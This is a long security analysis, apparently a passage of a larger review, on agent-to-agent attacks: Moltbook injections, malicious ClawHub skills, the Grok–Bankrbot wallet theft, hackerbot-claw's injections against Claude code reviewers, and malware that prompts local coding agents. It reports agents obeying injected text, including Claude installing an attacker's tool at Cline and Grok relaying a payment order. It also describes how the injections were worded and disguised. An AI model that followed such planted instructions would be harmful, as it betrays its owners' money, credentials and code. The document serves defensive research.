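No finding from these archives shows that an agent harmed its owner because of a post. The strongest evidence that agents acted on a stranger's instructions is that they reposted the m/askmoltys invitation, which contained instructions to copy its text.

| Observation | Highest level with evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the five counts | Attempted | No logs from the agents that read them |
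| Replies classed as compliant | Attempted, possibly acted on | A reply may not match what the agent did |
| Instructions for Rufio to delete its account | Attempted | None; Rufio carried on |
| Instructions to create a cryptocurrency skill | Attempted | No confirmed skill or payment |
| m/askmoltys invitation | Acted on and passed on once | Owners may have told some agents to repost |
| Crustafarianism | Possibly acted on and passed on | People also spread it |

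The table leaves out Zenity Labs' own link campaign, which reached the second level. In the m/askmoltys case, agents passed on the invitation but did no reported harm.

### Who was posting

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database with a key included in the site's web pages. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register any number of agents with a simple program.

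Riegler and Gautam found that less than 1% of registered agents appeared in their sample and warned that the rest might be a "dormant botnet" that an injection could activate. The Wiz figures suggest instead that most registrations had no working agent behind them. Permiso estimates the real population at 10,000 to 15,000 agents, while Gautam and colleagues recorded posts from 175,886 accounts over 78 days.

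Many of those accounts were probably not independent. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classifies 66.1% of 174,458 accounts as puppets. Most of the puppets had either posted at least three times in a row less than a second apart or published nearly identical text. Zhang and colleagues used different signals over the first nine days and found signs of coordination in only 13.7% of accounts. In the largest operation they found, 136 account names posted the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times.

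The account name on one of the earliest posts is especially weak evidence of who wrote it, because the site's database was open. Outsiders could read agents' access tokens and private messages and edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by changing a live one. An attacker could have inserted an injection into a popular agent's post. Wiz does not report that anyone did, but the site only closed this access early on 1 February, after Riegler and Gautam had finished collecting their sample.

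Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person gives orders at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

If an agent's intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, its CoV is about 0.18. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is also 4 hours, but the CoV is about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

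Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six phenomena that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and the lobster religion, to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from the site's design, and one was mixed.

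Li tested the method using a security shutdown of about 44 hours. Owners had to restore their agents' access by hand afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a far higher share than among all agents. This supports the idea that irregular posting is associated with human attention.

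Other evidence is less favourable to the method. Li expected irregular posting to be related to promotional language and to features of the owners' Twitter accounts, but found no significant link with either. Li thinks these signals reflect different kinds of human involvement. Timing may also be a poor guide to human involvement, since an agent may skip a post when it finds nothing worth posting about, and a person can schedule a script to post every four hours. The shutdown can also distort the measure. If the calculation includes the gap, an agent with twenty intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 has a CoV of about 1.4 and would count as human-influenced.

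Timing also doesn't show who chose an agent's goals. An agent that posts on schedule counts as autonomous even if its owner gave it a belligerent persona. Timing can also lead to an agent being misclassified as human-directed if its owner occasionally wakes it but lets it decide what to write.

For several of the attacks, the posting pattern is clearer evidence of human involvement than Li's measure. A script without a language model could have published the same slogan 4,999 times in a minute and posted thehackerman's injections. If scripts did this, these do not count as agent-to-agent attacks. Permiso found that two accounts running injections and financial scams, chandog and hyperstitions, shared an Ethereum wallet, which suggests a common operator. The agents that reposted the m/askmoltys invitation are a better example of agents delivering an attack, although they were repeating someone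 else's text.

In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says of the most manipulative accounts, "They were instructed to have this behaviour." That is plausible, but confirming it would require the accounts' configuration files or a statement from their owners. 10a Labs argues that a malicious post is equally dangerous to an agent reading it whether a person or another agent wrote it. That is true for an owner deciding what an agent may read, but it leaves open whether any agent on Moltbook decided by itself to attack another, and none of these studies documents a case in which one did.

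## Malicious skills in shared repositories

Other attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, where a single installation could give them much more than posting instructions on Moltbook could. From late January 2026, they published hundreds of skills that led to password-stealing malware. Most of this was ordinary crime by people against people, but a few skills targeted the agent itself. In one case, a supposed agent advertised a malicious skill to other agents.

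### What a skill can do once installed

Installing a skill means copying its folder, including the instruction file SKILL.md, to a place where the agent looks for skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads the full instructions when the skill's description seems useful for the task. An agent can also read a skill directly from a website. Willison notes that Moltbook spread this way, by asking owners to have their agents read a skill file.

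The skill then works with whatever access the agent already has. A skill can list tools in SKILL.md, but the list only approves those tools in advance and doesn't block others. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half showed signs of being able to run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or keys. Only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

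Most of these skills are harmless, and many need this access to work. But a malicious skill needs no more access than a useful one, so users can't identify it by its declared permissions.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, the first malicious skill on ClawHub appeared on 27 January, disguised as a trading bot. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. At the time, publishers needed a GitHub account that was at least a week old. The security company Koi (2026) exposed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Its report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, though a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

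The skills imitated tools that people might search for. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 51 for finance and social media. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped its name.

The malicious skills had professional-looking documentation, with instructions to install a helper program before using the skill. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open. Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. Both led to malware, which on Macs was Atomic Stealer. Its makers rent it to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month, and it can copy saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and the keys used to log in to other machines.

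Koi found six malicious skills that did not belong to the main campaign. Two contained a backdoor that ran during normal use and gave the attacker control of the machine. Another was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, which could contain API keys for paid AI services.

What the malware actually stole is unknown. Koi and Antiy CERT describe what it could take, but neither identifies a victim or estimates the losses.

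### Why the counts differ

Several companies counted malicious skills on ClawHub in February. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes a figure from Bitdefender. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* reports an audit by Straiker, which sells security for AI agents.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
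| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | Early February | Not given | A sample of unstated size | About 17% |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's upload history, total not given | Unknown |
| Straiker | By mid-February | 71 | 3,505 skills on ClawHub | 2.0% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills | Under 8% |

Antiy's number is the largest mainly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Of the 3,498 skills that remained after the removals, Antiy lists 60 as malicious, or 1.7%. This is close to Straiker's 2.0% of a similar total. Straiker also found 73 skills with high-risk behaviour, and counting them would bring its share to 4.1%.

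Koi's 824 appears to be a running total that includes the original 341. ClawHub had removed many of those by 16 February, so malicious skills probably made up less than 8% of those still available. Bitdefender's 17% is hard to compare with the other figures, because a sample with many new cryptocurrency skills would give a higher rate than the whole repository. The audit *ClawdPwned* found only 49 likely malicious skills out of 2,556. Its total is smaller than Koi's, so it may have collected the skills before the mass upload on 31 January or after the removals.

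Later papers mix these numbers up. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that over 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, while *SkillGate* (2026) gives the same percentage for 1,184. Koi's own figures put the 824 skills at less than half that share. *ASTELD* credits the 824 to Bitdefender instead of Koi. It also attributes 354 of the 1,184 packages to hightower6eu, but the account uploaded that many on 31 January alone and had reached 677 by 5 February.

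As on Moltbook, a few accounts produced most of the total. Antiy traced the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, and two of them uploaded 90%. The number of malicious skills therefore reflects how fast a few people could upload copies more than how many criminals were involved.

### Downloads, installations and victims

The 60 malicious skills that Antiy found still online had 14,285 downloads, or about 238 each. Even that figure may be too high, because *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings. O'Reilly had already used "What Would Elon Do?" to show how easy such inflation was.

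A genuine download doesn't prove that anyone was harmed either. Security companies download skills to scan them, and in ClawHavoc the user or agent still had to install the fake helper program. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads in June, although 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Automated programs may account for many of these downloads, so a few hundred downloads are weak evidence that people used a skill.

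TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August, gives the largest number. It reports that Zenity Labs found over 1.7 million downloads of one family of malicious skills. This is the total for many copies, not the number of people who downloaded them. The attackers cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials, so some users may have installed a version that was still harmless.

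A campaign called TrojanPony gives clearer evidence of a real theft. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents since July, and these installed a password stealer on Windows. On 26 November, the security company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, or copies made by other GitHub accounts, which don't show that anyone ran the malware. But 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them with a stolen access token. At least one person had therefore lost a credential, though the attacker might have obtained it without using this malware.

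### Whom the skills deceived

Sources disagree about whether ClawHavoc's instructions were meant for people or agents. Antiy says they tricked people into downloading a file or pasting a command themselves. Unit 42 says the agent carried out similar instructions. Both accounts are plausible, because given the same text, an agent with command-line access might run the command itself, while a more cautious one might ask its owner to do it.

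*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. In 86.3% of them, the user or agent first had to install a fake prerequisite. The study concludes that most of the sample was familiar software supply-chain crime in a new setting.

ClawHavoc was not an agent-to-agent attack. Human attackers uploaded the skills, and neither Koi nor Antiy reports that an agent published or recommended them. Antiy suspects that AI wrote the long documentation, but a criminal could have asked any chatbot to write it.

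### Skills that used the agent for fraud

Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that used the agent itself to carry out a scheme, without needing to install malware. One, called money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever the user asked a financial question, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. It then had instructions from the skill to always recommend these products through links that could earn the publisher a commission.

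The user saw what looked like independent advice from their own assistant. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill, so checking it before installation would not show what it would recommend a month later.

The other skill, letssendit, contained instructions for agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token, whose price rose as people bought more of it. The operator would buy at the lowest price before allocating any tokens to the agents. Outsiders might then mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand and buy too, which would let the operator sell at a profit.

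Unit 42 calls this pump-and-dump scheme a new use of a network of AI agents. It explains how the scheme worked but doesn't say how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost. Many agents would have taken part, but following the same skill does not mean they deceived one another. The operator used them against their owners and outside buyers.

Other skills tried to take lasting control of the agent. *MalSkillBench* describes two that rewrote the agent's identity and goals. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, of which 82 hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. Malicious installers were the largest group among these, with 34 skills. Others connected the agent to an attacker's server to receive orders, or planted more hidden skills to keep the attacker in control. This resembles the storage step of the laboratory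 worms, but it happens on a single agent.

### A supposed agent that promoted its own skill

The closest case to an agent-to-agent attack through a skill involves an account called BobVonNeumann. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes how the account presented itself as an AI agent on Moltbook and recommended a skill called bob-p2p-beta to other agents. The account's operator had published the skill on ClawHub under the name 26medias.

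The skill supposedly connected agents to a marketplace for online services. It instructed them to save the private key to their owner's cryptocurrency wallet in an unprotected file, buy a token called $BOB and send all payments through the operator's server. The only server still running listed no services. According to payment records, the wallet that created the token had funded the server's wallet, so the same person or group probably controlled both.

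Somalkar and Regalado of Straiker conclude that a human was behind the persona. This doesn't rule out an agent-to-agent attack, since an agent might have written the posts on the human's orders. Straiker does not provide any agent's instructions or logs, which could settle the question.

There is also little evidence that the attack succeeded. Regalado told SecurityWeek that agents installed the skill and that the compromise then spread between agents without further human involvement. But neither SecurityWeek nor Straiker's report identifies an affected agent, a stolen payment or a second agent that passed the skill on. The $BOB tokens were worth only about $2,400 in total, which suggests few agents had bought them. Straiker dates the token to December 2024, more than a year before Moltbook opened, so the operator may have adapted an older scheme.

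The published evidence in this case shows only an attempt, the first level of success. Agents also promoted the Crustafarian installer on Moltbook, but few of them repeated its command.

### What audits of skill repositories found

Researchers have also audited skills on ClawHub and other marketplaces. Their estimates of how many are malicious differ by a factor of more than 30, largely because they used different tests.

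*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. About 5% showed signs of malicious intent, according to Pandey and colleagues' summary, and 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). A vulnerability is a weakness an attacker might exploit, and an honest author can create one by mistake. *Agent Skills in the Wild* notes that it may have missed malicious skills that marketplaces had already removed.

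*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) applied a stricter test. It screened 98,380 skills, flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and confirmed 157 of those as malicious by observing their behaviour. The true number could be higher because skills that weren't flagged were not tested further.

| Study | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Likely malicious intent | About 5% |
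| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malice confirmed from behaviour | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub's own review | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | "Malicious" or "suspicious" verdict | 5.4% |

A skill can be flagged as malicious without harming the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues describe one flagged as malicious for promoting ways to evade websites' bot detection. In Pandey and colleagues' audit, about a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly offensive hacking tools, which a security tester might install on purpose.

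Pandey and colleagues also checked for threats their automated analysis had missed. They read 140 skills it had rated harmless and found no malicious ones. From this, they estimate that at most about 2.1% of the skills rated harmless are malicious, which could still mean about 125 of the 5,971.

### ClawHub's screening and what got past it

ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills when it launched in January, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). By 22 June it had 65,175, too many for a small team to read. In its first response to ClawHavoc, ClawHub removed known malicious skills and began hiding any skill that at least three users had reported.

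ClawHub then added automated checks. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on a skill's files, and another program looks for suspicious patterns in its code and text. A third scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to examine what an agent would do if it followed the skill's instructions. ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, combines these results with information about the publisher and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. On 31 May, nearly all of these ratings came from GPT-5.5.

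Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that the three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. They measured the overlap between two scanners as

overlap = skills flagged by both / skills flagged by at least one

The overlap between scanners was 10.4% or less for every pair. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. Part of the reason is that VirusTotal's antivirus engines recognise known malware in files, whereas SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent risky powers.

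ClawScan also rated 37.8% of all skills suspicious, meaning somebody should review them before trusting them. If ClawHub blocked them all, it would lose many useful skills. One suspicious skill belonged to a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had built a genuine remote control for a TV device but had not fully disclosed other ways to send it commands.

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. VirusTotal caught 25% and the pattern-based scanner 22%. The reviewers thought 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed a closer look, though these were not necessarily malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files exactly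 matched a March archive, so the rates may not apply to ClawHub as a whole.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five clearly malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including money-radar and letssendit. Two others, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake-prerequisite trick that Koi had exposed in February. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. The fifth hid Atomic Stealer in a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show what share of malicious skills ClawHub's screening missed.

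Checks before publication also can't catch harmful content that an attacker adds later. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June test in which a security company advertised a harmless-looking skill that linked to further instructions, then changed the content behind the link after the skill had passed every check. The money-radar skill relied on the same weakness to control its recommendations. Many legitimate skills have a similar weakness. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' audit that relied on other software, 99% used at least one component that was not tied to a fixed version. An attacker who took over such a component could change what the skill did without editing the skill itself.

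Other repositories have had similar problems. In late November, one of the TrojanPony skills was still on the marketplace skills.sh, which listed it as having passed three independent security audits.

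## Reported incidents in coding pipelines and crypto payments

Some companies use AI agents to review code that thousands of programs depend on, or to send payments. A hijacked agent can do more damage in these jobs than on Moltbook. Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers tried to turn several of these agents against the people who relied on them. In one case, a public reply from an AI made a payment bot send a stranger cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000. In other cases, the agent refused, or the text that misled it came from a person or an ordinary program.

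### A payment bot that obeyed Grok

Bankrbot is a payment bot that takes orders in plain language on the social network X. Its developer, Bankr, creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's AI model, which replies to users who tag it. Anyone who could get Grok to post a payment order to Bankrbot could therefore spend the money in that wallet. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, says nobody at xAI administered it.

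CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs an attack on 4 May 2026 from posts on X. A user posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok. Grok translated it in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and contained an instruction to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the user's address. Bankrbot sent them. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the X account behind the message disappeared within minutes.

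The transfer is certain because the blockchain records it publicly. The use of Morse code is less certain because the attacker deleted the message before CryptoSlate could review it. Sources also differ on how the wallet got full transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker unlocked them by giving the wallet a Bankr membership token, while CryptoSlate reports that the wallet already held one.

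Estimates of the amount taken range from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says 80% was returned, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. Some reports describe the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group of DRB holders, calls it theft and says the attacker offered to return the money only after being identified by the community.

Bankr describes the attack as a prompt injection against Grok, but Grok may have only answered an ordinary request to translate Morse code. The attack worked because Bankrbot treated a post from Grok's account as the wallet owner's decision. Grok was a confused deputy, with authority over a wallet that the user had no right to use.

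This case meets the definition of an agent-to-agent attack. A person directed it, Grok sent the command without anyone approving the reply, and Bankrbot acted on it. It is unclear whose money it was, but Bankr did not want its bot to pay a thief. The attack reached the third level, harm to someone. The command made only one hop, from Grok to Bankrbot.

0xDeployer says an earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing prompt injections to another, but the developers lost this rule when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok and lets owners turn off payments ordered through replies on X. The block does not cover other automated accounts that repeat what users tell them. CryptoSlate recommends limits that apply no matter who seems to be asking, such as a spending cap and a list of approved recipients.

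Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* mentions an earlier incident in which an OpenAI developer's bot mistakenly gave away all its tokens, worth $250,000. That would count as an agent-to-agent attack only if another agent had persuaded the bot to do so.

### Attempts to hijack AI code reviewers

Software projects on GitHub often use *workflows*, programs that start automatically when somebody reports a problem (an *issue*) or proposes a change to the code (a *pull request*). Some workflows start an AI agent to sort the issues or review the changes. More than 10,000 public workflows use Anthropic's component for running Claude, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, an account by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper for the software company Datadog. Since anyone can open an issue on a public project, these agents routinely read text from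 strangers.

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking GitHub workflows. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog found that between 27 February and 2 March the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories. On 1 March, Robinson (2026) warned open-source developers about the campaign in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* and rated its severity as high.

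Most of these attacks targeted automated workflows rather than an AI. They exploited an old mistake, in which a workflow runs code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions. The number that succeeded is unclear. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the report from the security company StepSecurity that first exposed the campaign, gives figures of four, five and six in different places, probably because the post grew as the attacks continued. In *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar counts three confirmed cases: the vulnerability scanner Trivy, the software directory awesome-go, and a project called Akri. Datadog's account adds a fourth, confirming that the attacker ran code in one of the company's workflows and uploaded a harmless change.

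Two of the targeted projects used Claude in their workflows. One was ambient-code/platform, where Claude Code reviewed every pull request after reading CLAUDE.md, a persistent instruction file much like OpenClaw's AGENTS.md. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw submitted a pull request that replaced this file with instructions for Claude to add a line to the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request. Because of a mistake in the workflow, Claude loaded the attacker's version of the file as if the project had written it.

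Claude, running as Sonnet 4.6, identified the text as an injection and opened its review with a warning. It also noted that every later Claude session would load the same instructions if the project accepted the change. Twelve minutes later, the attacker rewrote the instructions to look like an ordinary review policy and tried again. Claude refused again and advised the project not to accept the change.

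Sharma adds that the attack would have failed even if it had fooled Claude, because the workflow did not allow Claude to edit files. That restriction would have prevented the change to the front page, but Claude could still comment on pull requests. If fooled, it could have posted the false approval, and a hurried human might have trusted it.

The other target was Datadog, where Claude sorted new issues and passed them to the right team. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw opened two issues there, 14 minutes apart. In the first, it told Claude to put the attacker's label on every open issue. In the second, it told Claude to add the attacker to a file listing who is responsible for the code, but under a name that did not exist, so the change would have had no effect. In both, it also asked for a short, fun story about hackerbot-claw. Claude refused both times. The attacker knew some of the defensive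 wording in Claude's instructions, perhaps from reading them in the public repository, and told Claude to ignore them.

The text of the Datadog issues, which Datadog published, shows that they contained injections, although Cohen treats them as decoys. Counting these issues, there were four attempts on two projects, and none got past the first level.

Four refusals are not enough to show that such agents are safe. Datadog's post quotes test results for three Claude models. Given 100 attempts, an attacker had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% in only ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance p that a single one succeeds follows from the chance P of at least one success in n attempts:

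p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

This gives about 0.2% for Opus 4.6 and 8.4% for Haiku 4.5. Four attempts would then have a 1% chance of success against Opus 4.6 and about 30% against Haiku 4.5. These figures are rough because real attackers learn from failed attempts, but they suggest that the refusals depended partly on which model the projects had chosen.

### Who was behind hackerbot-claw

Sharma presents the campaign as the start of an era in which AI agents attack other AI agents. Whether the campaign fits that description depends on how much of the work an AI did.

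Cohen found strong signs of automation. In one case, the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project. It also labelled its sessions in a uniform format and recorded the result of each attempt on a public scoreboard. An ordinary script could have done these things, and the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 ran the account comes only from the account's profile.

There were also signs that a person was involved. Someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the account's own workflow by hand, always within two daily periods that would suit someone in the Americas. Half an hour after the account stole a powerful access token from Trivy, it began updating its profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which made it less conspicuous. The targets were well-known organisations, each with a specific weakness.

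Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and the strategy, while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. If so, the attempts on Claude were agent-to-agent attacks, because an agent delivered the text, but they do not show that an AI decided to attack another AI. The requests for fun stories could have been a model's idea or a person's joke.

The motive is also unclear. On Trivy's front page, the attacker boasted of revoking the stolen token to keep the project safe, but had also used that token to delete 97 releases and publish a malicious add-on. The attacker's profile asked for donations in cryptocurrency, and by early March neither of its wallets had received any.

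### Malware that prompts the victim's own agents

Attackers used Trivy's stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of its extension for code editors. When a developer opened a project, the extension looked for five AI coding agents on the machine, including Claude, Codex and Gemini. It started any it found in the background, with their permission checks turned off, and gave them a prompt included in the extension.

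The first prompt was about 2,000 words long. It presented the task as a forensic investigation in which the law required the agent to collect passwords and keys and send them out through every channel it could find. The second version was a simpler instruction to write a report on the developer's tools and login tokens, then upload it to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account. The upload would have looked normal, since developers upload files to GitHub all day.

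*CVE-2026-28353*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms the first version, and OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) records both versions. No theft is known, and it is unclear how many developers installed them. Cohen searched for public repositories with the name specified in the second prompt and found none. This is only weak evidence that nobody lost anything, because the first prompt used other channels.

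An attacker had already used the technique in August 2025, in a much larger campaign through Nx, a software build tool downloaded over 3.5 million times a week, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker stole a token for publishing new versions of Nx, then released more than a dozen containing malware. When a developer installed one, the malware collected passwords and access tokens and posted them in a public repository under the developer's name.

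The malware also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. The attacker changed the prompt during the campaign. The first version described the files in detail, the second described the agent as an authorised security tester, and the third was a plain request for a file search. The claim about security testing made the agents refuse more often.

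Because the malware posted what it found in public, researchers could measure how well the hijacked agents had worked. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, based on data from over 1,000 cases, reports failures at every stage:

- About half of the victims had none of the three agents installed.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini less often.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches.
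- Many of the searches covered only Nx's own folder, which contained nothing sensitive.

Overall, the agents helped to steal files in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords, found a similar result using another method. Of 366 machines where the malware tried to use an agent, 95 (26%) had the list of files the malware had requested. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, but Wiz's data suggests that expired accounts, missing credit and folder limits were also common causes, so the other 74% cannot be treated as a refusal rate.

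The campaign did serious harm, but little of it came from the agents. Wiz verified more than 2,000 distinct secrets and counted over 1,700 users whose secrets the malware made public. The 20,000 files that the agents helped find contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The malware's ordinary code stole the GitHub tokens that the attacker then used to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz found over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian found 10,767.

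The Nx incident does not meet the definition of an agent-to-agent attack, because the agents received their instructions from a fixed program written by a person, and no other agent took part. Malware running on a computer can start an AI tool as it can any other program. The agents' refusals still matter because they occurred on victims' machines with permission checks turned off, conditions that laboratory tests rarely reproduce.

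The Trivy extension used the same method but is harder to classify, because an agent may have written its prompt or published the extension. If the language model behind hackerbot-claw did either, the extension was an attempted agent-to-agent attack, like a malicious skill that an agent uploads. If the human operator took over after the token theft, it was the same kind of attack as Nx. Cohen's account of the campaign does not establish which happened.

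### The unauthorised release of Cline

In the attack on Cline, the agent that read the attacker's text probably obeyed it. Cline is a coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow that started Claude Opus 4.5 whenever somebody opened an issue. Claude could run commands, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

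The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January. In *Clinejection*, Khan describes a test on a copy of the project. The title of a test issue looked like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper tool before continuing. Claude installed it every time. An attacker could have put any code in the tool.

The workflow had few permissions, so this did not give the attacker immediate control of Cline's releases. But the workflow shared temporary storage with another one that published a new test version every night. An attacker could plant files there, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and steal the tokens it used to publish Cline.

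Khan sent several more messages over the next five weeks and got no useful reply. Meanwhile, the test copy was public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions (spelled with an "l" to resemble GitHub's own) had opened it on the real Cline project on 28 January, with a title very similar to Khan's. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed several times in a way Khan recognised, because Khan's own publicly available attack tool leaves the same traces.

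Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour. Cline also replaced its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which users install its command-line program. The next day, someone claiming to have working credentials emailed Khan anonymously. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all the credentials.

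On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The only change was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The release stayed up for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some were probably automated. Cline's code editor extensions, which most of its users have, were not affected.

The damage was therefore limited. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline calls the payload benign. Still, some people received an agent they had not asked for, which could access most of their machine if they started it. The attacker could just as easily have published a password stealer.

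The one gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a log showing Claude obeying the issue of 28 January. Khan considers the issue sorter the most obvious way in, and Bargury is highly confident that glthub-actions stole the token through it, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that the exact method remains unconfirmed. The copied title, the failures a few days later and the working token fit together well, so the attack probably reached the second level through Claude and the third through the release.

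Claude complied at Cline but refused in the attacks a month later. The models differed (Opus 4.5 at Cline, Sonnet 4.6 at ambient-code), and so did the wording. The issue title at Cline made the installation look like a routine step in the job Claude was already doing. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw told Claude to ignore its instructions, an obvious sign of an attack. Laboratory worms also spread best when the action they requested was disguised as useful maintenance. A better-written issue might have worked better at Datadog, although the workflow there had no access to sensitive secrets.

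Bargury's title says that one agent compromised another to deploy a third. The agents are Claude, Cline and OpenClaw, but none of them tried to deceive another. An account that Bargury believes belonged to a human bug hunter tricked Claude into running the attacker's code. This led to the theft of a token, which someone used to publish Cline with OpenClaw attached. The day before, the same account had been looking for flaws in a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for that purpose, which supports Bargury's belief.

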